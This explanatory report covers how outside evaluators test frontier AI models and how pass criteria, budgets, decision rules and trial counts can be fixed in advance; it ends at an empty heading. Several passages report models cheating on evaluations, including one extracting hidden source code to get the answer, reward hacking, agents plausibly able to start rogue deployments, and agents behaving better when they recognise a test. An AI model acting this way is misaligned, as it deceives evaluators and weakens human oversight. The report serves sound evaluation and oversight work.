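# Pass criteria fixed in advance in third-party AI evaluations, and the independence of evaluators

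## How outside evaluation of AI systems works

In a third-party evaluation of AI, an organisation outside the company that built an AI system tests the system or checks claims about it. These evaluations mostly cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train and sell. These companies also test their own models, usually with better access and more staff than any outsider has. However, they have a financial interest in releasing the models, and the public sees little beyond what they choose to publish.

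The developer, the company that builds the system, controls nearly everything an outsider needs for a test, including the model, the documents, the staff and the schedule. The third-party evaluator runs the tests or reviews the developer's claims. Better-known evaluators include METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that measures how much AI agents can do on their own; Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour; and SecureBio, which tests for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, estimated in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there are a few dozen such organisations worldwide. The report's readers, such as customers, insurers, investors, policymakers and sometimes a regulator, cannot repeat the test and have to decide how far to believe the report. Government institutes in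 Britain and the United States also test models.

### Evaluation, assessment and audit

People in the field use "evaluation" and "assessment" loosely, but the difference matters. The glossary of OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines an evaluation as a particular test or measurement, and an assessment as a broader judgement about whether the evidence supports a claim. An assessment may draw on test results, documents, interviews and a look at the company's processes. For example, a virology exam for a model is an evaluation, while the conclusion that the model would not help a novice make a weapon is an assessment based on the exam score and other evidence.

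An audit is a narrower kind of outside evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technologies and claims to assure others that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. An auditor therefore needs something to audit against. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration made the same point in *Independent Evaluations* (2024), which says that calling an independent evaluation an audit requires criteria for both the audit and the auditor.

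Someone with access to the model can check a test result by rerunning the test, and anyone can check an audit finding against a published standard. Readers of an assessment mostly have to trust how the assessor weighed the evidence.

### From informal pilots to work inside the companies

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, test early versions of the model. METR has since described its work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as "informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or research collaborations", and said that it audited neither model, although some observers thought it had audited GPT-4. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody had formally committed to letting the findings affect a release. It also had too little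 access. OpenAI wrote in GPT-4's system card (the document a developer publishes alongside a model to describe its tests and risks) that the testers could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. OpenAI added that a reliable judgement would need both fine-tuning and access to the final version.

Outside testing then expanded to include several kinds of work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists three: outside laboratories running their own tests, reviewers examining the company's methods, and subject experts trying the model and filling in surveys about it. For gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI had reviewers examine its own worst-case experiments because, it said, few outsiders had the infrastructure to run them. It published which recommendations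 it adopted and why it declined the rest. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of developers, divides the field in much the same way. In the Forum's account, developers bring in assessors at the times and depths that will yield the most useful information, so the developer chooses both.

METR's work moved from testing models towards examining companies. For its evaluation of GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, it added an "assurance checklist" of questions for OpenAI. METR reported that the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). That October it reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had written about its own models (METR, 2025), and by November it was planning periodic assessments of whole companies (METR, 2025). The first, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI,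 ran in February and March 2026.

Governments became more involved in outside evaluation during 2026. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes, issued guidance for outside evaluators in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). After a summer in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, executives of six companies signed a White House document promising, among other things, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Anthropic brought in the consulting firm Accenture to work inside the company. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported.

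It is debatable how much of this counts as auditing. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and wrote that frontier AI auditing, in the full sense they gave the term, did not yet exist, and that most evaluators had only the access an ordinary user has. But they counted METR's review of Anthropic's report among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

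### One engagement, from first contact to published report

An engagement is a single piece of evaluation work with its own contract, scope and report. METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is a typical example.

An outside evaluation starts with an invitation from the developer and a deadline. Dave Kasten of the evaluator Palisade Research told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. The developer and evaluator then agree on terms, typically in a private, one-off contract. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement.

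OpenAI gave METR access to the final checkpoint (a checkpoint is a version of a model saved at one point in its training) and to a "railfree" version without the usual refusals. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI supplied a guide to its preferred harness, meaning the prompts, tools, control code and retries through which a model carries out a task. OpenAI also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk.

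METR then ran its suite of software tasks to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had run on the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, its usual practice, the estimate was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Excluding the cheating attempts raised it to 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, and counting cheating as success raised it to more than 270 hours. METR did not regard any of these as a robust measurement.

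The outside test of GPT-5.6 Sol was inconclusive, so METR based its conclusion partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. From those scores and the long-term trend, METR inferred that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research, or that it met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks.

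Finally, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. METR reports that it did not change any conclusions or substantive wording as a result, and that both sides understood the review to be about confidential material. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and the decision to release the model remained OpenAI's. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

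### Judgements instead of pass marks

The only threshold that GPT-5.6 Sol had to stay under in METR's report on the model comes from the developer's own policy, and METR states only a belief about whether it did. Other recent reports end similarly. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that the same model beat every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of four knowledge benchmarks. In a later test of its safeguards, the model refused 66% of high-risk biological requests, while the best models refuse over 90%. SecureBio reports this comparison but does not call 66% a fail. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a four-company pilot, concludes that AI agents inside the companies "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge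 or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

In the autumn, METR questioned the method of another Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. In November, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, as NDTV reported in *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Most published outside evaluations of frontier AI, then, contain a judgement, along with scores if there was a test.

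There are decent reasons not to fix pass criteria in advance. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that frontier capability tests lack technical standards, which makes results hard to compare. NTIA noted that without agreed standards an audit may have to weigh many factors, although one of its commenters wanted something as close as possible to a yes-or-no question if auditors were to be liable for false assurance. Brundage and colleagues worry that criteria can turn into box-ticking. Mechanical rules can also mislead, as in the case of GPT-5.6 Sol, where a rule applied to METR's data would have produced a verdict from numbers that METR itself did not trust.

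Evaluators usually hope the companies will invite them back, which can bias their judgement. METR was unusually frank about this in the pilot report, writing that its need for good working relations with the companies had shaped the process. It also wrote that it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions, but readers can't tell how much the relationship affected the report.

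### Where the developer can influence the outcome

The engagements so far suggest eight places where a developer can affect what the public reads, even when acting in good faith.

1. It can write the criterion. The "Critical" threshold that METR applied to GPT-5.6 Sol is OpenAI's own.
2. It can change the criterion later. One of Anthropic's critics, Nathan Calvin, complains that the third version of its scaling policy dropped earlier commitments to slow down or stop, as thezvi relates.
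3. It can know the test. A developer that has seen the questions can train for them, even by accident, and the score then rises without the risk changing. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private for this reason.
4. It can choose which version of the model the evaluator gets, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.
5. It can limit access. SecureBio agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and got four, NPR reported, against the 20 or more that evaluators often need according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard in the field.
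6. It can edit or withhold the report. In contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, evaluators had to submit their work for written approval before publishing. METR's four-company pilot removed that right for the public report, but any company could still drop out silently.
7. It can choose the evaluator and pay it. OpenAI offers payment to all its outside assessors, never contingent on the result, and some decline. Those who decline still need the developer's permission to see an unreleased model.
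8. It can ignore a fail and release the model anyway.

### What fixing the criterion first can do

A pass criterion specifies what result counts as a pass and how it is measured. It includes a threshold, which is the number that separates acceptable from unacceptable results, and a decision rule for turning the measured results and their uncertainty into a pass or a fail. Pre-commitment means fixing the whole criterion before anyone sees a result, in a form that others can verify.

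Suppose OpenAI and METR had agreed that a model passes if its time horizon is below 24 hours (the figure is invented). GPT-5.6 Sol would pass at 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures, fail at 71 hours if they are excluded, and fail by a wide margin if they count as successes. Anyone who chooses among these treatments after seeing the results can therefore choose whether the model passes. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but the confidence interval for that estimate extends to 40 hours, so the result still depends on whether the threshold applies to the estimate or the upper bound. A rule written in advance would have settled how to count cheating and which number to use, and could also have specified how much cheating invalidates the test.

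Publishing the pass criterion before testing directly addresses the risk that it will be changed later. If the public knows the test and its threshold, it is also easier to notice when a result is missing or a summary discusses something else. The criterion can also specify the model checkpoint and the minimum number of working days for testing, so that providing four days instead of five breaches the agreed terms. However, it cannot force the developer to provide the right model or the full testing time.

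Fixing a pass criterion in advance does less to solve other problems. A developer that writes the criterion can make it lenient and then keep to it. Publishing the criterion lets critics object early, but they may not know enough about an unreleased model to see that the bar is low. Publishing too much detail can also tell the developer what to train for. The evaluator still depends on the developer for access and perhaps for money, and a developer that approaches several evaluators may find one willing to accept an easy threshold. A fixed criterion also doesn't prevent a release. If no contract, law or customer attaches a consequence to failing, the developer can publish the failing result and release the model immediately.

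## What a checkable pass criterion contains

A pass criterion is checkable if someone who took no part in the testing could apply its text to the test records and reach the same verdict. This takes more than a threshold such as 24 hours or 1%. The developer and the evaluator also have to settle the claim they are testing, the version of the system, the tasks, harness and budget, how they will score each attempt, and how they will turn the scores into a verdict. They need rules for runs in which the model refuses, the task is broken or the model cheats. If they leave any of this open, someone will have to choose after the results are in.

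In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published test results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, such as the maximum output length. For agentic tests, in which a model works through many steps with tools, every record lacked the evaluation plan and its limits. Some of these details may exist in documents that the collection missed. In about half of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, their scores differed by more than 5%, although this count does not account for chance variation.

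### The claim

In its May 2026 guidance, OpenAI sorts the claims that outside evaluators test into three types and matches a harness to each. To test whether a model has a capability, the evaluator should use the strongest setup a capable user could reasonably build. To compare models, the evaluator should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and use either one shared harness or a set chosen beforehand. To test safeguards, the evaluator should attack them as the strongest credible adversary would, within a stated budget.

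If the parties don't write down the claim being tested, someone can later cite a result for one type of claim as evidence for another. Suppose a model does badly on a hacking test that uses the same basic harness for it and its rivals. The score supports the claim that the model did worse than its rivals under equal conditions, but it is weak evidence that the model cannot hack, because nobody tried hard to make it succeed.

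The claim also determines who benefits from a weak test. The developer wants a high score on a commercial benchmark and will look for settings that raise it, but it wants a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities, so a poor harness, a small budget or many refusals help it pass.

OpenAI's guidance leaves out claims about propensities, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. OpenAI says nobody yet understands well how the harness affects tests of these claims, since a harness that supports longer runs may also change the kinds of unintended behaviour that appear. This is a significant gap for pass criteria, because a limit on how often an agent may take prohibited actions is a claim about a propensity.

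### The system and the tasks

A product name is not enough to identify a system, because different versions can share it. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on a reasoning benchmark run by ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation. The o3 that OpenAI released the following April was a different version, according to a notice now at the top of ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. A pass based on the December score would have applied to a model that customers never received.

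Settings can matter as much as versions. ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark from the same foundation, consists of small unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the highest effort on the benchmark's standard harness. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* warns that different hosting companies may also serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for example because one of them stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save money. It advises evaluators to record the host, the model version, the reasoning effort and whether the safeguards were on. A later section covers how an outsider can confirm that the recorded version is the one that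 ran.

The criterion should also specify which tasks count and how many there are. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it compared the model with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Agents' Last Exam benchmark. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model was used, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. The exclusion may be reasonable, but it could have raised or lowered Fable's score, depending on how hard those nine tasks were. Anyone who decides on exclusions after seeing the scores can know which effect they will have.

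Evaluators also need separate tasks for tuning, because they usually adjust prompts and settings until the test runs properly. If they do this on the tasks that produce the final score, they fit the test to the answers. The International Network's guidance describes this as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the field. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, with no overlap.

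### The harness

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated the ARC-AGI-3 harness after a puzzlingly low score. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages when the history grew too long. OpenAI reran the public games with two settings changed so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old messages instead of losing them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% (OpenAI, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings in its official scores to keep comparisons fair.

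In September, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. OpenAI based its launch publicity on the higher score, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapter, according to ARC Prize figures relayed by thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. With any pass mark between those two scores, the model would fail with the standard harness and pass with the adapter.

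Neither score is wrong. ARC Prize treats one as a comparison of models through the same minimal interface, and the other as a measure of how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. OpenAI's complaint was fair, since the two settings match how it runs the model in its own products. But OpenAI looked for the fault because the score was disappointing, and a developer has much less reason to investigate a low score on a test of whether its model can build weapons.

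The parties can fix the harness by recording the exact version of its code and every setting. If they want to run two harnesses, they can write down beforehand which one decides the verdict. The developer often knows best how to get good performance out of its model, so its advice is worth getting before they fix the harness. OpenAI asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. That makes sense for finding out what users could do with a model, but it also means the developer supplies some of the tools used to test its own model.

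### The budget

The budget limits how long the model can keep trying. Evaluators usually set it as a number of attempts and a number of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to break into step by step. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget, as OpenAI notes in its guidance. An evaluator who stops at 10 million tokens can therefore report weaker hacking ability than one who stops at 100 million, even if everything else is the same.

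A small token budget cuts off the hardest tasks first. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would need. On one range that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated that the best models succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks about 2 hours long with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks about 14 hours long with 50 million. Extra budget does not help everywhere, since on a healthcare benchmark every model levelled off within its usual budget.

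Despite these findings, AISI has used the low cap of 2.5 million tokens to track progress over time, because without it models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. A low cap is defensible for comparing models, but for a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, the budget should reflect what a real attacker could afford. AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more tokens still extend what a model can do. Under a pass criterion based on the same idea, a score that is still rising when the budget runs out could show that the model has the capability, but not that it lacks it.

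### The scoring rule, the threshold and the decision rule

A scoring rule specifies what counts as success in one attempt, who or what grades it, and how to combine several attempts at the same task. Evaluators often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds in 10% of single attempts and the attempts are independent, its pass@10 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A criterion that only mentions a "success rate" leaves room to choose either figure.

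The choice of grader can also affect the result. Many evaluations use another AI model to grade open-ended answers, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says evaluators should check these grades against human judgements on a representative sample. A criterion therefore has to specify the grading model, its instructions, and what happens if its grades differ from the human judgements too often. Otherwise either side can ask for a new grader when it dislikes the grades.

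The threshold needs a unit as well as a number. If an agent takes 200 actions in every trial and two of them are prohibited, its violation rate is 1% of actions but 100% of trials.

The decision rule sets out how to handle uncertainty, which testing laboratories have long experience of doing. ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. If a customer wants a statement that an item passes or fails a specification, the laboratory must define the decision rule and, unless the specification already contains one, agree it with the customer. Its report must identify the rule. Suppose a metal rod may be at most 10.0 mm thick, and the laboratory measures 9.9 mm, with an uncertainty of 0.2 mm either way. The rod passes if the rule uses only the measured value, but fails if the rule requires the whole range to lie below the limit. The standard permits either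 rule but requires the laboratory to consider the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting the item.

AI evaluators could adopt this practice almost unchanged. But the customer in an AI evaluation is usually the developer whose system is being tested, so agreeing on the rule with the customer prevents disputes about the result without protecting outsiders from a rule that is too lenient.

### Refusals, broken tasks and cheating

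METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, initially gave an estimated time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking (getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the work). Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI.

The reviewers were right to remove successes that the model had gained by cheating. Still, this lowered the estimate, which favors the developer on a safety test, and the size of the reduction depended on what the reviewers counted as cheating. For its own tasks, METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. This definition works only if the task instructions state what is disallowed. METR also believes that the wording of those instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the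 parties should fix the wording in advance too.

Discarding the suspicious attempts can remove important evidence about a model's ability. When METR tried this with GPT-5.6 Sol, it had no data left for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. Marking the attempts as failures keeps the data but may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it honestly.

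A pass criterion needs a rule for scoring refusals, and the right rule depends on the claim being tested. Refusing a harmful request is the desired result in a test of safeguards, but in a test of dangerous capabilities it doesn't show what the model could do. Counting a refusal as a failure in a capability test makes the model look safer than it is. In its guidance, OpenAI asks evaluators to report how many attempts refusals affected.

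Tasks can be broken, for example by wrong answer keys, missing files or unreliable tools, and evaluators often discover this by reading transcripts. If they search only failed attempts for broken tasks, every task they remove raises the score, and if they search only successes for cheating, every correction lowers it. It is safer to check the tasks before the test and afterwards to have either all transcripts or a random sample reviewed by people who do not know how close the result is to the threshold.

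### What auditors require of criteria

ISAE 3000 is accountants' general standard for checking claims about things other than past financial results. Under it, a practitioner may give an opinion only if the criteria are suitable, meaning relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) gives the example that an auditor cannot check the claim that a system "is fair" but can check whether it selects people from different groups at rates within a defined tolerance.

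Most of the parts described above help make a criterion reliable, which in ISAE 3000 means that different practitioners using it would get reasonably consistent results. A reliable criterion can still be unsuitable. If the test covers office work but customers use the agent to run servers, the criterion is not relevant to them. A criterion is incomplete if it leaves out a type of harm that would change the customers' decision, and it is not neutral if someone picked the tasks to make the system look good.

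Under ISAE 3000, practitioners can presume that criteria issued by recognised bodies are suitable, but they have to judge the suitability of criteria written for a single engagement. Brown, who runs an algorithm-auditing firm and would like the field to adopt the standard, says that most criteria in AI auditing are of the second kind. The European Union modelled its audits of very large online platforms on ISAE 3000. Brown reports that the audit firms handled questions about procedures well but had few criteria for judging how the algorithms behaved, and had to develop their own.

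The practitioner's opinion can give one of two levels of assurance. With reasonable assurance, the practitioner states that the claim is fairly presented. With limited assurance, the practitioner reports only whether they found anything to suggest that the claim is materially wrong.

Accountants also offer a service called agreed-upon procedures, under a separate standard (ISRS 4400), in which they give no opinion. The client and the practitioner agree on exact steps, the practitioner carries them out and reports the findings, and readers draw their own conclusions. For an AI agent, the practitioner might report running 1,000 trials with a named harness and finding a prohibited action in three of them, but would not state that the agent is safe or that 1,000 trials of this type were the right test. The standard does not require the practitioner to be independent of the client, although the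 report has to address independence.

A fully specified pass criterion makes an AI evaluation more like an agreed-upon procedures engagement in auditing. The evaluator has less discretion, so the developer has less to influence, but the evaluator also takes less responsibility for whether the test is meaningful. To keep that responsibility without adding discretion over the result, the evaluator could report the result under the criterion and give a separate opinion on whether the criterion suits the claim. The evaluator would give this opinion before testing, when it does not yet know whom the opinion will help.

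### A specimen clause

The following clause is an illustration with invented figures. It sets a pass criterion for an AI agent that does office work. The agent passes if it takes a prohibited action in at most 1% of trials.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | On office tasks like those in the task pool, the agent takes a prohibited action in at most 1% of trials. Prohibited actions are: sending data outside the test network; using a credential that the task did not supply; changing or deleting files outside the task folder; and disabling, altering or evading a monitor or the scoring code. Failed attempts at these actions count. |
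| System | The checkpoint whose digital fingerprint appears in Annex A, hosted by the developer, at high reasoning effort, with the system prompt and safeguards that customers will get. |
| Tasks | The evaluator draws 1,000 tasks at random, and 100 reserves in a fixed order, from a pool that the developer has not seen. The evaluator uses none of them for tuning. |
| Harness | The code version and task instructions in Annex B, with a browser, a command line and email. Neither party changes them after the first counted trial. |
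| Budget | One trial per task. A trial ends when the agent finishes or reaches 5 million tokens or four hours. |
| Scoring rule | A trial counts as prohibited if it contains one or more prohibited actions. Software flags suspicious trials. Two reviewers, who do not know the running total, separately read all flagged trials and 100 random others. A third reviewer settles disagreements. If the 100 others contain any prohibited action, the reviewers read every trial. |
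| Threshold | 1% of trials. |
| Decision rule | The agent passes if the upper limit of an exact one-sided 95% confidence interval is no higher than 1%. With 1,000 trials, this allows at most four prohibited trials. Five or more is a fail, even if another rule would make the result void. A void result is not a pass. |
| Refusals | A trial in which the agent declines the task stays in the count. If the agent declines more than 50 tasks without a prohibited action, the result is void. |
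| Broken tasks | Before testing, the evaluator confirms that a person can complete each task by permitted means, and replaces any that fail this check from the reserves. No task leaves the set afterwards. If a server fault stops a trial, the evaluator runs it again once, and any prohibited action in the first run still counts. |
| Cheating | A shortcut that involves a prohibited action counts as one. The evaluator reports all other shortcuts, and those trials stay in the count. |

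Without the refusal rule, an agent that declined everything would pass. The decision rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, so an agent with seven prohibited trials fails even though its observed rate is only 0.7%. The next section explains how such a rule follows from the number of trials and the risk of a wrong verdict.

An outsider with the records could check much of this clause mechanically, including the code version, the budget, the number of tasks and the arithmetic. Someone still has to judge whether the list of prohibited actions covers the harms that matter, and whether the task pool resembles the work customers will give the agent. The clause also gives all prohibited actions equal weight, from a stray file edit to an attempt to disable the monitor. The budget is a guess about how long an agent must work before bad behaviour appears. An agent that recognises the test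 may also behave better than it would elsewhere.

Reviewers may still disagree about how to score a trial. Suppose the agent finds a password in a shared document and uses it to finish the task. One reviewer may say that the task did not supply the password, and another that the document was part of the task. Worked examples in an annex would settle some such cases in advance, but agents will produce others nobody foresaw. The evaluator should therefore publish the number of disputed trials next to the verdict. If three trials clearly involve prohibited actions and two are disputed, the reviewers' reading of those two decides whether the agent passes.

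## Choosing the threshold and the number of trials

The specimen clause passes an agent that takes a prohibited action in at most four of 1,000 trials. To write such a rule, the parties have to choose the 1% limit, how often a system at that limit may pass by luck, and how often a clearly better system may fail by bad luck. They can then calculate the number of trials and the number of failures allowed.

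### Where the 1% comes from

The 1% threshold depends on how much harm a prohibited action does, how often the agent could take one, and how much of that harm the people affected will accept, so no statistical method can supply it. In an invented example, a company gives the agent 10,000 tasks a day. At a rate of 1%, the agent takes a prohibited action in 100 of them. If each incident costs $200 to put right and the agent saves $5 per task, incidents cost an average of $2 per task and the company still gains $3. It would break even at a rate of 2.5%. But its clients, whose data the agent may leak, get none of the savings and may want a limit far below 1%.

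Industrial and military testers who use sampling plans first choose which defect rates to accept and reject, and what risk of error to allow. STAT T&E COE's *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* (2013), from a US military testing centre, gives an example in which the user wants to accept lots with 10% defects and reject lots with 20%, with a 10% risk of error either way. The resulting plan is to test 86 items and accept the lot if no more than 12 are defective.

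Evaluators may be tempted to base the threshold on the number of trials they can run instead of on the harm a failure would cause. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. For robots, *Physical AI* (2026) gives a limit of 13.9% after 20 such trials and 5.8% after 50. An evaluator who has the budget for 300 trials knows that a run without failures would support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1%, and may propose 1% as the threshold for that reason.

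For rare and severe harms, an acceptable limit may be too low for any test to confirm. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 prompts with no harmful result can rule out a harm rate of 1% with a 5% risk of error, while ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. By the same reasoning, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives a figure of about three billion clean runs for a limit of one in a billion. Kaur checked eight AI safety test suites and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

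Kaur recommends making tests better at distinguishing safe systems from unsafe ones rather than adding more trials. Suppose a team of attackers can break 90% of unsafe systems and only 10% of safe ones. One failed attack by that team is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts from a passive benchmark designed to detect a harm rate of 0.1%. The 90% and 10% are illustrative, and an evaluator would need systems already known to be safe or unsafe to measure the real figures.

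### From two error rates to a number of trials

A false pass is a pass for a system that does not meet the limit, and a false fail is a fail for one that does. Suppose the trials are independent and the system has the same true rate *p* of prohibited trials throughout. The chance of exactly *k* prohibited trials in *n* is then given by the binomial formula:

P(*k*) = [*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

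The simplest rule allows no failures (*k* = 0), which reduces the formula to (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 300 trials, a system with a true failure rate of exactly 1% passes with probability 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049, or about 5%. Systems above that limit are less likely to pass, so the rule keeps the chance of a false pass to about 5%. But a good system with a true rate of 0.2% passes with probability 0.998³⁰⁰ = 0.548, so it fails almost half the time.

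Running more trials and allowing a few failures makes both errors rarer. With 1,000 trials and up to four failures allowed, the chance of passing is the sum of the chances of exactly zero, one, two, three and four failures. At a true failure rate of 1%, the chance of exactly two failures is 499,500 × 0.01² × 0.99⁹⁹⁸, or 0.22%.

| Prohibited trials in 1,000 | True rate 1% | True rate 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
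| 0 | 0.004% | 13.5% |
| 1 | 0.04% | 27.1% |
| 2 | 0.22% | 27.1% |
| 3 | 0.74% | 18.1% |
| 4 | 1.86% | 9.0% |
| Chance of passing | 2.9% | 94.8% |

If the rule allowed five failures, the system with a 1% failure rate would pass 6.6% of the time, so a 5% cap on false passes permits at most four failures.

Quality engineers write such a plan as a pair (*n*, *c*), the sample size and the most failures allowed. NIST's *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?* describes one standard method, which is to pick two points on the curve that shows the chance of passing at each true failure rate, then solve for *n* and *c*. Here the two points are roughly a 5% chance of passing at a rate of 1% and a 95% chance at 0.2%. The curve between them also matters, because the developer's system may have a rate in that range.

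| True rate | 300 trials, no failures | 1,000 trials, up to 4 | 1,000 trials, up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 44% | 99% |
| 1% | 5% | 3% | 58% |
| 2% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | 1% |

A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, fails the specimen clause more often than it passes. The planning method in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) assumes a true failure rate of about half the limit. With a limit of 1% and both error rates at 5%, it requires about 3,100 trials. The required number grows as the true rate approaches the limit, as *CORE-RL* (2026) also notes. No practical test can reliably tell 0.95% from 1%.

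The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to use this kind of calculation, called power analysis, where possible. Its guidance does not cover how to interpret results, so it recommends no error rates.

### Margins below the limit

The last column of the table shows a rule with no margin, under which the system passes if its measured rate is at most 1%. A system whose true rate is exactly 1% passes 58% of the time. Testing laboratories call this rule simple acceptance, or shared risk. The risk of wrongly accepting an item under it is up to 50%, according to *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) from ILAC, the global association of bodies that accredit laboratories.

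To reduce the risk of false acceptance, laboratories can accept only measurements that are better than the limit by a margin called a guard band. In ILAC's table, a guard band equal to the measurement's 95% uncertainty cuts that risk to under 2.5%, and one of 0.83 times the uncertainty cuts it to under 5%. The specimen clause also has a guard band, because its limit is 1% but the measured rate must be at most 0.4% to pass.

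A guard band can also favour the party under test. ILAC cites the World Anti-Doping Agency, which adds its margin above the threshold, so a laboratory reports an athlete only when the measurement is clearly over the threshold. A developer could propose the same rule for an AI agent, which would then fail only if its measured rate were well above 1%.

ILAC also describes verdicts with four grades: pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. Under the clause, five to ten prohibited trials could count as a conditional pass, since the measured rate would be within the limit but too close to it for confidence. A conditional pass tells readers more than a simple fail, although a developer might leave out the word "conditional" when publicizing the result.

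According to ILAC, the recipients of a verdict specify the decision rule and therefore take the risk that the verdict is wrong. However, an AI developer's customers usually have no say in the rule.

None of these margins accounts for a flaw in the test itself. If the harness rarely gives the agent a chance to misbehave, the measured rate will be too low however many trials the evaluator runs. The parties could add another margin for this, but they would have to choose its size by judgement.

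### Trials that are not independent

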